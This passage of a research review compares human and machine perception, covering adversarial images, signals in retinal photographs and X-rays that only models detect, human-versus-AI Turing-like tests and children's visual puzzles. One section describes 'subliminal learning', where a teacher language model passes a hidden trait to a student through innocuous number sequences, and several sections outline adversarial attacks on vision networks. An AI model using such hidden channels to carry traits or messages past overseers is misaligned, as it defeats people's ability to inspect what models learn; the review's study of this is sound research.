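Other researchers have narrowed this account without overturning it. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks, and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them, so at least some adversarial examples are just errors. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are one source of the weakness. Goh also pointed out that their definition of non-robust features would cover a mixture of a robust, useful feature with a fragile,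 useless one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that networks trained on such mixtures would have failed on ordinary pictures, and theirs did not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers superposition as a rival explanation. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. If that is the main cause, we learn more from the flips about how networks store information than about the pictures.

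The philosopher Cameron Buckner raises a different doubt in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He accepts that the features predict labels but denies that this makes them real properties of cats and dogs. He describes a third category between signal and noise, the artefact, which arises from the way a system processes its input. You can work out where the sun was from a lens flare, but the flare was not in the scene. Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a jagged patch in his visual field, whenever he cycled through a certain German forest in bright sunshine, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly without being part of it.

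Buckner leaves open whether non-robust features are artefacts. Some birds have plumage that looks dull to people but vivid to other birds, which have an extra type of colour receptor, and the extra colours are real even though people can't see them. He suggests two ways to tell real features from artefacts. If many dissimilar methods find the same feature, it is less likely to come from any one of them. And if changing the feature changes the thing itself, the feature is not an artefact. The five network designs are weak evidence of the first kind, because they had different architectures but were all trained on the same altered pictures.

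An artefact that predicts the label can improve success rates as much as a real feature does, as long as the pictures keep coming from the same source. The difference matters when the camera or the processing changes, because the artefact may then stop predicting the label.

### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

None of this shows whether the same changes affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this under conditions chosen to make an effect likely. They computed each change to fool ten networks at once, with each network's input passed through a filter that imitates how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. They allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, which people can notice. They showed each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst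 of black-and-white patterns, so that people would make mistakes even on unaltered pictures.

The 38 participants chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. As a control, the researchers added the same change upside down, which kept its size and texture but misaligned it with the picture. They found that the computed changes influenced people's answers.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the size of the effect in an experiment with the same design and number of participants. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the computed change than with the upside-down one. Part of this difference may arise because the computed change covers up whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog, while the upside-down version covers something less important.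 When 50 other people judged cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made slightly more errors with the computed change, 13.5% against 8.9%.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given surprising labels to some pictures, and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

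Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments and, for most of them, reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was often close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the network on two pictures out of 48 counted as better than chance. By their calculation, 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed. The table gives seven of the results they recalculated as average agreement.

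| Task | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, 8 to choose from | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 labels | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered corner, 2 labels | 73% | 50% |
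| Objects with altered surfaces, 2 labels | 60% | 50% |

All of these are above chance, but some only slightly. Dujmović and colleagues then changed the wrong answers that people could choose from. The network labelled one pattern, which contained a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. With three random alternatives, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of such pictures. When the alternatives also fitted the visible features (lighter, missile and table lamp for the orange curve), agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The network had selected its answer from 1,000 labels with over 99% confidence. People seem to have used colour and outline to rule out implausible answers, which is very different from how the network classified the pictures.

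Zhou and Firestone's explanation of the remaining agreement is still attractive. People distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog. A classifier can't express this difference, so some of its absurd answers may come from having to pick a label. This doesn't explain the panda classified as a gibbon, because Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find a gibbon in that image. They attribute this more to the limits of the eye than to those of the mind, since changes of that kind are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor.

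### A bias of two percentage points

Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked and used much smaller changes. In each trial of their main experiments, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, the researchers altered one copy of an omelette photograph to push networks towards the label "cat" and the other to push them towards a different label. They asked people which copy looked more like a cat. Both copies showed the same omelette, so any consistent preference had to come from the alterations.

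Each of three such experiments had about 390 participants and used changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 255. On average, people chose the copy that the networks favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Each experiment had a weakness. In one, people might simply have preferred the sharper copy. In another, they might have picked the copy that looked more distorted, although a control experiment indicated that they had not. The omelette design avoids both problems, because people chose differently from the same pair when asked which copy was more like the other class instead of which was more like a cat.

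At the smallest change, two brightness levels, people followed the alteration in 52% of trials, while a network that wasn't used to make the pictures followed it in 85.3%.

How much these results have in common depends on what one measures. Whether a pattern changes an answer depends on how well the perceiver detects it and how much weight it gets against everything else in the picture. The paired design nearly removes the effect of weight, because everything else is the same in both copies. The large difference that remains is in detection, though people's lapses of attention account for a little of it. If every pair had the same 52% chance of a matching answer and people judged independently, a majority vote would need about 690 people to reach the network's 85%.

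Still, the people's rate is not 50%, and a crowd of that size would also perceive these patterns, so the human visual system does not discard them entirely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. They also found that changes computed on a vision transformer swayed people more easily than those computed on a convolutional network. When choosing directly between the two, people picked the transformer version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer's changes tended to follow the edges of objects.

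The difference in weight appears when people have to name a single altered picture. They made few errors even when the alteration was as large as 16 brightness levels, while networks mostly changed their answers. People and networks can therefore share a bias of two points and still behave in almost opposite ways.

It is also unclear whether greater sensitivity to these patterns is a strength. In the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, sensitivity to fragile patterns let a network classify ordinary pictures correctly without any help from visible shapes. The same sensitivity lets an adversary make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Whether humans or networks score higher on average therefore depends on what share of the test images are adversarial.

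### Images that defeat people or divide them

Researchers can also make pictures that a network classifies correctly but people can't recognise. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered pictures so much that the object is lost in coloured noise, while computing the changes so that the network keeps its correct answer. Five people recognised 85% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 8% of the most altered ones, while the network's accuracy stayed at 100%.

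The experiment's design produced much of the 92-point gap. The network scored 100% because Borji kept only pictures that it still classified correctly. Random noise of the same overall size reduced people's accuracy to 5%, so the computed change was not especially harmful to them. People could also answer "cannot tell", and did so for 83% of the most altered pictures, whereas the network had to name a class. Other networks struggled too. A second one classified 48.5% of the most altered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and with larger photographs, almost none of the signal carried over from one network to another at the largest changes. The surviving signal was mostly usable only by the network for which Borji had computed it, so these pictures provide little evidence about what models in general can see.

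People disagree with one another about other images. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of handwritten digits that left a network nearly undecided, or that two networks classified differently, for example as a 3 and a 7. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. More than half of the images produced real disagreement, and people mostly chose one or both of the two digits the researchers had aimed for.

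Networks are uncertain about some of the same images that people disagree about, but the overlap was initially weak. For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement was only 0.08 before it was trained on people's answers and 0.74 afterward. Further training on a single participant's answers improved the prediction of that person's choices for 241 of the 246 participants. Individual people therefore have their own category boundaries, which are stable enough for a network to learn. Wei and colleagues used these differences to make images that a chosen pair of people would classify differently, and succeeded more often than a random baseline. A claim that "people" see a 3 in such an image would be false for many of them.

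### Whether human-like models are harder to fool

If adversarial examples fooled models because models see differently from people, models that see more like people should be harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with 118 vision models and 106 benchmarks, some comparing models with recordings from primate visual cortex and others with people's responses. They attacked every model with very small changes of at most one brightness step.

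Average similarity to the brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in how well models resisted adversarial changes, and average similarity to people's behaviour explained about 7%. Several of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with resistance once the changes got larger. The best predictors were narrower measures, mostly of how a model responds to texture or whether it goes by shape when shape and texture conflict. "Human-like" is therefore too broad a description to predict resistance, much as it was too broad to rank models consistently on distorted pictures.

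Some attacks recolour or partly redraw the picture instead of making tiny changes. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six such attacks against a network trained on adversarial examples, and had 346 people rate real and altered pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). People noticed the changes from all six. The attack that fooled the network most often, on 92% of pictures, had the lowest average rating (−1.69), and the one that fooled it least often, on 8%, had the highest (−0.52).

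Fazlija and colleagues conclude that how well an attack fools the network is unrelated to how well it escapes people's notice. Their figures suggest something closer to a trade-off, since ranking the six attacks on each measure gives nearly opposite orders (a rank correlation of −0.83), though six attacks are too few to be sure. When they tried the pictures on four more networks, how real a picture looked to people had almost no correlation with how many of these networks it fooled. An attack counted as fooling people if the picture looked untouched to them, even if they still recognized what it showed.

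People and models also differ in the tampering they notice. Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rate the same kinds of picture. It marked 95% of the pictures from the most conspicuous attack as modified, but only 29% of those from the attack people found hardest to spot. On average, people still rated the pictures from that second attack as more likely modified than real.

Networks have become harder to fool, but the problem remains in 2026. According to Borji, training on adversarial examples is still among the most widely used defences. In Borji's tests, a small network without any defence got no attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right, while the same design with adversarial training got 45% right. Larger networks may do better. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 100% to 74%, and it gave no protection against the large changes that leave the network's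 answer intact. Still, the gap between people and networks is not a fixed property of machine vision. Veerabadran and colleagues list several things that have made networks more resistant, including more training data, training on several tasks at once, and feedback connections like those in the brain.

### An unequal search

In nearly all of these comparisons, researchers searched for the pictures on which a particular network does worst, using full access to its weights or to those of similar networks. They then showed people the same pictures. The network's accuracy on them is close to its worst case, but people's accuracy is only an upper limit on theirs, because nobody chose the pictures to be hard for people.

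In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a standard digit-recognition network misread 89.4% of digits altered to fool it, but only 40.9% of digits altered to fool an adversarially trained network. The second result alone would understate the standard network's weakness by more than half. Tests on people are always like the second test, because they use images altered to fool a model rather than the person.

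No one can run the same search on a person, because it requires knowing how each small change to the input would affect the answer, and Elsayed and colleagues point out that researchers have no such access to the brain. But there is reason to expect that a search would find adversarial examples for people too. People make mistakes under ordinary noise, and Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier which does so must also have adversarial examples, if its inputs have enough dimensions.

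Some researchers have used a network as a stand-in for a person when searching for image changes that mislead people. Veerabadran and colleagues describe one group that trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in monkeys. Pictures altered with its help swayed both monkeys and people, although the changes were easy to see. Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that small changes computed on standard networks did not affect people, but small changes computed on adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted people's classifications. Human vision thus seemed immune partly because standard networks were poor stand-ins for it.

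This limits what adversarial examples can establish about ranking. If "pictures altered to fool this network" counts as a kind of item, people do better than the network on it, so the network cannot dominate them. A company that expects attackers to copy its network has good reason to treat these pictures as a separate kind. Having people check them is a real advantage, because attackers can practise on a copy of the network but not on a copy of a guard.

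The same result is weak evidence about who sees better. Suppose researchers could search for the worst cases of any two perceivers, and the pictures that fooled one did not always fool the other. Each perceiver would then do worse on the pictures chosen against it, so the two would count as incomparable even if one were much better at everything else. A more informative test would measure the smallest change that flips each perceiver's answer, with equal effort spent searching on both. Researchers can estimate that size closely for networks, but for people, the searches by proxy show only that it is no larger than the changes that have already worked.

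## What can models detect that people cannot?

Adversarial changes are artificial, but ordinary photographs and scans also contain patterns that people miss, and some of these carry true information. Human-imperceptible features are patterns in data that a model can use but untrained people cannot report or act on. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs fit this definition, but they are of little use to people who can already recognize the objects shown. Medical images are better examples because models can answer questions about them that doctors can only guess at.

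### Sex from retinal photographs

Poplin and colleagues trained their networks on 1.78 million retinal photographs from UK Biobank, a British health study of volunteers, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 for both 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. UK Biobank used the same model of camera for everyone, so differences between cameras cannot explain the result there.

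The photographs held weaker clues to other facts about the patients. In UK Biobank, the estimates of age were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 for guessing the average age for everyone. The estimates of systolic blood pressure were off by 11.4 points, compared with 14.6 for guessing the average. The AUC for telling smokers from non-smokers was only 0.71.

To locate these clues, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that also produce a map of the regions that most influence the answer. Ophthalmologists studied the maps for 100 photographs without knowing what each network was predicting. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps don't show which features within a region influence the answer, and the larger networks may have relied on other regions.

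Both groups of test patients came from the same sources as the training data, which makes the task easier. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a network that Korot and colleagues trained only on UK Biobank photographs judged sex correctly 86.5% of the time on that collection and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Most of what the network had learned therefore applied beyond UK Biobank, though some was specific to it.

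A 2025 follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, describes a network that predicted sex from only 2,967 retinal photographs of patients with diabetic eye disease. The researchers matched the men and women for age, ethnicity and disease severity, so the network could not have inferred sex from these.

People had no such success at judging sex from retinal photographs. The Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* reports that 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts took the test, and both groups averaged 50%. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage, perhaps because they normally know a patient's sex already and have no reason to look for it in the retina.

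### Race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from several types of scan. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT, and 0.81 on mammograms. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social category, so it need not correspond to any single physical trait.

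The networks might have been using something else that differs on average between racial groups, such as weight or disease. The researchers tested this by trying to predict race from each of these factors alone, and by removing information from the pictures.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
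| Chest X-rays with bone and other bright areas dimmed | 0.945–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

The patients' characteristics, even in combination, predict race far less well than the pictures do. The last two rows probably understate how much of the signal survives, because the researchers added the noise and blur only to the test pictures. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, also filtered the training pictures. Networks then predicted race well from coarse structure alone until the blur became severe, and from fine detail alone even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

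The signal is also spread across the image. Banerjee and colleagues divided chest X-rays into a three-by-three grid and trained networks to separate White patients from others. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network that saw only one square from the top row scored 0.87 or 0.88, but one that saw only the middle square of the bottom row scored 0.60. A radiologist who looks for a fracture or a tumour in a particular place would have little practice at combining evidence from across the image.

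We are less sure how poorly people do at this task than at the one with retinal photographs, where ophthalmologists scored 50%. Gichoya and colleagues cite a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among radiologists that inferring race from a chest X-ray is almost impossible. That belief is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a test score. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a system for describing how two sets of radiology images differ, says that clinicians cannot do this and that nobody trains them to.

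### Anatomy or the way the picture was taken

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify which features the networks used. They argued that differences in equipment and local practice could not fully explain the result, because networks still succeeded when all the data came from one machine or one hospital. In two of the datasets, all patients had gone through the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race".

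Later work casts doubt on that presumption. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter which found that technical settings such as the view contribute heavily to race detection. The view depends on the direction of the X-ray beam, which usually passes from back to front through a standing patient and from front to back through a patient confined to bed. If one group has more bedside X-rays than another, the view becomes a clue to race, even within a single hospital. Sutariya and Petersen also cite a study by Burns and colleagues that predicted race from only the number of pixels at each level of grey, without their positions in the image.

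*RadDiff* trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients. It then compared X-rays of White and Asian patients for which the network was more than 95% confident, and concluded that race prediction is "largely driven by non-biological confounders". This conclusion seems too strong, because describing how two sets of pictures differ reveals clues the network could have used, but the network may have used others that are harder to describe.

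It is also unclear how much of this information remains in networks trained for medical work. Researchers can test this by training a network to diagnose disease, freezing it, and training only a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal numbers. Banerjee and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86 this way, while Sutariya and Petersen obtained 0.64. Sutariya and Petersen left out side views, kept one picture per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the training pictures, because earlier work had linked such steps to lower bias. Some of the signal Banerjee and colleagues found may therefore have come from the type of view, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much.

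Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Glocker and colleagues in which race was about as easy to read from a network trained on everyday photographs as from one trained to diagnose a disease, so even the 0.64 result does not show that diagnostic training teaches a network about race. Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the race signal from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from another hospital and hardly affected diagnosis.

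This dispute affects what the comparison shows about people. Radiologists can usually recognise a bedside X-ray, so if the view supplies much of the signal, they can already see part of what the networks use but have never had a reason to connect it with race. That part of the signal would also be an artefact in Buckner's sense, and might disappear in a hospital with different imaging practices. Whatever the signal's source, Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model used race to misdiagnose all Black patients, radiologists looking at the same scans could not tell.

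### Subliminal learning

Networks of several designs can identify a patient's race from X-rays about equally well. Other signals seem to be detectable only by particular models. Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known example, "subliminal learning", in 2025.

Researchers instructed one language model, the teacher, to show a trait, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with cats. The teacher continued sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", without mentioning cats. The researchers then trained a second model, the student, on these numbers, and it sometimes acquired the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes students that named cats as their favourite animal and answered in character ("Purrfect! Cats, of course!"). The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also produced it in two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B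 and Gemma 3 4B.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a student that had started from a different model, it generally did not pick up the trait. A likely reason is that a trait slightly changes the probabilities of many unrelated outputs, including numbers, in a pattern that depends on the model's weights. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher may match the numbers most easily by taking on the trait as well, while a student with different weights can match them without it.

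The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a model by training a small set of added weights instead of all the existing ones. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. If LoRA is the cause, then a shared starting model is not sufficient for the effect, and the same student might not pick up the signal under another training method.

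Subliminal learning is detection only in a loose sense. Training on the numbers changes the student, but the student is never asked to judge whether they came from a cat-loving teacher, and it might not be able to identify their source. People with the right tools could also detect the signal better than most models. Anyone who can run the teacher with and without the instruction can calculate how probable each sequence is in both cases and add up the small differences over thousands of sequences. An unrelated model that only read the numbers would probably learn nothing about cats. This signal is therefore not evidence that models in general perceive more than people.

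### Turing-like tests

The source of an answer can also be hard for people to detect. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October, collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. They then had 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decide whether answers came from a person or a machine, in 72,191 tests. The table shows how often the human judges were right, using figures from a 2025 version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*

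| Task | Right about people's answers | Right about AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 67% | 46% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 55% | 61% |
| Naming objects in a picture | 53% | 63% |
| Eye movements over a picture | 63% | 50% |

The average of the two columns is between 52.5% and 58% for every task, where guessing would give 50%. The AI judges did better overall. In most of them, a language model turned the text into numbers, and a simple classifier used those numbers to separate human answers from AI ones. For picture descriptions, the AI judge correctly identified 72% of the human answers and 83% of the AI ones without seeing the pictures. For conversations, it correctly identified 65% of the human answers and 67% of the AI ones, although it saw only one sentence at a time and people saw the whole exchange.

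These classifiers had trained on labelled examples, whereas most of the people had not. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave people feedback on a small number of examples and retrained the classifiers on the same number. People then did better than the classifiers at judging picture descriptions and colours, the classifiers did better on word association, objects and eye movements, and the two were about equal on conversations. Much of the classifiers' overall lead therefore came from having seen more examples.

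People and the classifier also had trouble with different machines. BlenderBot, an older chatbot, was the hardest conversational system for people to identify and the easiest for the classifier. The likely reason is that people judged the sense of the whole conversation, while the classifier used patterns within sentences. None of the properties compared, including sentence length, punctuation and word frequency, reliably separated people from machines across the tasks.

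The classifiers were less accurate on text from systems they had not been trained on. They still beat people on picture descriptions and word association, but did slightly worse than people on conversations. Accuracy on word association was nearly perfect when a classifier used numerical representations of words taken from the same model that had produced the associations. As with subliminal learning, a model's traces were easiest to detect using that same model.

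People did much better when they could ask questions. In a live version of the test, each judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the judges identified every one correctly. They made some mistakes when the machine was Llama 3 70B without its safeguards, though their accuracy rose with longer conversations. Most of the tested systems were old by late 2026, so newer ones may be harder to identify. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes another 2026 study, in which people in a live Turing test often could not distinguish advanced language models from people. The models were much worse at passing as human without instructions to adopt a persona.

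### Whether people can learn to see these signals

People may miss a pattern because their eyes don't register it, or because they see it but haven't learned what it indicates, so the word "imperceptible", which suggests a permanent limit, doesn't always fit. People can also use a pattern without being able to describe it. Most people can tell a man's face from a woman's at a glance, but would have trouble listing the proportions that differ.

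Asking people what they notice would miss knowledge of this last kind, so researchers make them choose between two answers, even if they feel they are guessing. The ophthalmologists scored 50% on such a test, which suggests that they had no useful unspoken knowledge of sex differences in the retina. The test doesn't show whether they could acquire any.

Researchers had to work out what the networks were using before they could teach it to people. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) studied a network that could predict sex from retinal photographs. It mapped the regions of each photograph that influenced the prediction and generated artificial images that strongly activated parts of the network. The researchers used these to form hypotheses, which they tested by measuring real photographs. Men had a darker area around the optic disc and, in general, more prominent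 blood vessels.

In the later study, Oruc and colleagues taught 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts the distinguishing features that this kind of analysis had found. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 66% in both groups, according to the Centre for Brain Health. People could therefore see at least some of the relevant features, but hadn't known what to look for.

The trained groups were still much less accurate than the networks. If the evidence for men and women follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, 66% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72, while Poplin and colleagues' AUC of 0.97 corresponds to about 91% accuracy. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* gives an intermediate AUC of 0.78 in young adults for a simple statistical formula that combines known features of the retina, including the paths of the vessels, the shape of the disc and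 the colour around it. The studies used different photographs, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that describable features account for some of the networks' success, and that much of the rest comes from features nobody has yet named or from combining many weak ones. People also had far less practice than Poplin and colleagues' networks, which learned from more than a million labelled photographs.

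Every piece on a chessboard is in plain view, so eyesight does not limit what players notice. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions. Four players are too few to tell how many others could learn the concepts, and solving selected positions is easier than recognising the same idea during a game. Still, even players this strong had something to learn from AlphaZero.

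Teaching people does not always work. Zhang and colleagues gave their human judges feedback, but the judges' scores improved only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The judges learned which of their answers were right but were not told what to look for, whereas Oruc and colleagues told people what to look for in the retina. Longer practice might have helped, or people may need a description of the feature before they can use it.

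Training may not be enough when the limit is what the human eye can see. Banerjee and colleagues' networks identified race from faint detail in which radiologists saw nothing recognisable. Software might amplify such detail or convert it into a number that a person can read, but the person would then depend on the software to find the signal.

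## What do people see that models miss?

Most people can follow one line through a tangle, or judge whether a car will fit between two others, without being taught, but models often get both wrong. Ophthalmologists, by contrast, had to be taught before they could see sex differences in the retina.

*BabyVision*, published by Chen and colleagues in January 2026, is a set of 388 children's puzzles designed to measure abilities of this kind. Adults solved 94.1% of them, nearly twice as many as Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at the time.

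### Puzzles for children

In Count 3D Blocks, the solver counts the cubes in a drawing of a stack, including any hidden behind others. Adults made no mistakes, and no leading commercial model got more than 20.5% right. Another puzzle shows three pieces of rubbish, each joined to a coloured bin by a winding line. Gemini 3 Pro swapped the bins for a plastic cup and an apple core because it changed lines at a crossing. In a third puzzle, the solver must find the piece that fits a gap in a structure of hexagons. Gemini described the outline of each piece, including a "shoulder" on one and a narrow neck on another, and then chose the wrong piece.

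Chen and colleagues also gave a short, 20-puzzle version of the test to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each age group, all from one school. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points, or about four puzzles.

### Turning pictures into words

Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to a "verbalization bottleneck", in which a model translates a picture into language before reasoning about it and so loses whatever language cannot express. On this account, the model keeps "a red car on a road" but loses the exact curve of an edge. People can compare two shapes directly, or follow the path through a maze with a finger, without describing anything.

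"Language" is a loose term here, because a typical vision-language model converts each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, which it processes alongside the words of the question. Those numbers can hold detail that no caption would mention. The model might therefore lose detail when it produces the numbers, or later, when it writes out its reasoning sentence by sentence.

If words are the obstacle, more words should help least where the solver has to follow a continuous path, and one experiment fits this prediction. Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen3-VL model on 1,400 similar puzzles and rewarded it for correct answers, which mainly encourages longer written reasoning. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, and its score on completing flat patterns nearly doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%. On puzzles about following lines and paths, its score went from 10.8% to 9.6%. That drop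 is about one puzzle in 83, so the training probably did no harm, but it didn't help.

Models have so far done poorly even when they draw the answer, which should avoid the difficulty of putting it into words. Chen and colleagues gave 280 of the puzzles to three image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best of them, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%. None of the three drew a correct route through a maze or along a tangled line. The comparison with models that answered in words is rough, because those were different models and a drawn route had to match the correct one exactly. But it suggests that having to use words is not the only problem.

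A model that can write and run code could, at least in principle, get around the bottleneck. It could write a program that starts at the first pixel of a line, steps to the next pixel of the same colour, and keeps going straight at each crossing until it reaches a bin. The model would then only have to read off which bin it was. A correct answer reached this way would not show that the model can follow a line unaided.

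### Inferring what a picture does not show

The answer to most of these puzzles is visible somewhere in the picture, but *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests what people work out from a scene without seeing it directly. It excludes tasks that a sharp close-up would make obvious and tasks that require special expertise. The remaining 522 tasks use 288 still images and 234 silent video clips. Models and people answered in their own words, and a language model checked whether each answer got every required point right.

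The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in each of the four areas, with an example of each.

| Area | Example | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | What happens after someone switches a track by hand? | 97.0 | 58.2 | 44.0 |
| Space | Would a vehicle fit between two parked cars? | 94.9 | 53.6 | 44.9 |
| Social life | Why does someone stop running after a bus? | 89.1 | 46.1 | 34.8 |
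| Patterns and context | What does a beaker's hidden label read, given its neighbours? | 89.2 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

Overall, 20 people scored 93.1%, partly because the test included only tasks on which reviewers agreed unanimously. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the paper's 25 models, at 53.6%. Scale Labs, which runs the public leaderboard, has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about four points, so either model could be better.

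Misreading what the questioner wanted does not fully explain the models' errors. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% without the pictures, so most of its correct answers came from looking at them. People often knew more than they thought. They reported being unsure about 63 of the tasks and still got 85.7% of those right.

Of the 25 models, 21 did worst on social life, where the right answer is also least certain. Guo and colleagues treat results about people's thoughts and feelings as measuring agreement with their annotators, who may share a culture, rather than as facts about the people in the clips. A model that reads a scene differently from the annotators may be missing something, or it may have learned from people with different habits.

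GPT-6 Astra dominates Claude Opus 5.5 across the four areas in the table, leading on three and tying on the fourth. It no longer does when the tasks are divided into 11 kinds. On tasks about whether something is within physical reach, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 59% and GPT-6 Astra 22%, which is consistent with 16 and 6 out of 27 tasks. A ten-task gap is unlikely to be luck in a single comparison, but this is the largest gap of 11, which makes luck a more plausible explanation.

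Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging an object's size or which way it faces. Another 41% came from what they call latent inference, meaning a wrong conclusion about something out of view, such as an earlier event or a motive. Only 5% came from faulty logic applied to correct observations.

Perception and latent inference are hard to separate. The most common cause of failure, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. Guo and colleagues count this as latent inference, but someone who overlooks a cue has arguably failed to see it. If these failures were counted as perceptual, perception would account for about 74% of all failures, even though the test's designers had tried to exclude purely perceptual tasks. Under either classification, very few of the failures look like errors of reasoning.

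Different models also tended to go wrong in the same way. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason, so a second model would often have been a poor check on the first.

### What cropping and zooming repaired

Guo and colleagues reran 388 of the tasks with models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model work in many steps and use software, so the models could crop and enlarge a picture or go back over a video. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. Two OpenAI models in Codex gained 4.9 and 7.5 points while taking far fewer steps. The best result was 59.3%, from GPT-6 Astra.

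The table adds up the failures of all four models by cause. It leaves out some of the smaller causes.

| Cause of failure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missed cue | 154 | 110 |
| Wrong size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Wrong facing direction | 117 | 93 |
| Overlap in the picture mistaken for alignment in depth | 102 | 101 |
| All causes | 944 | 759 |

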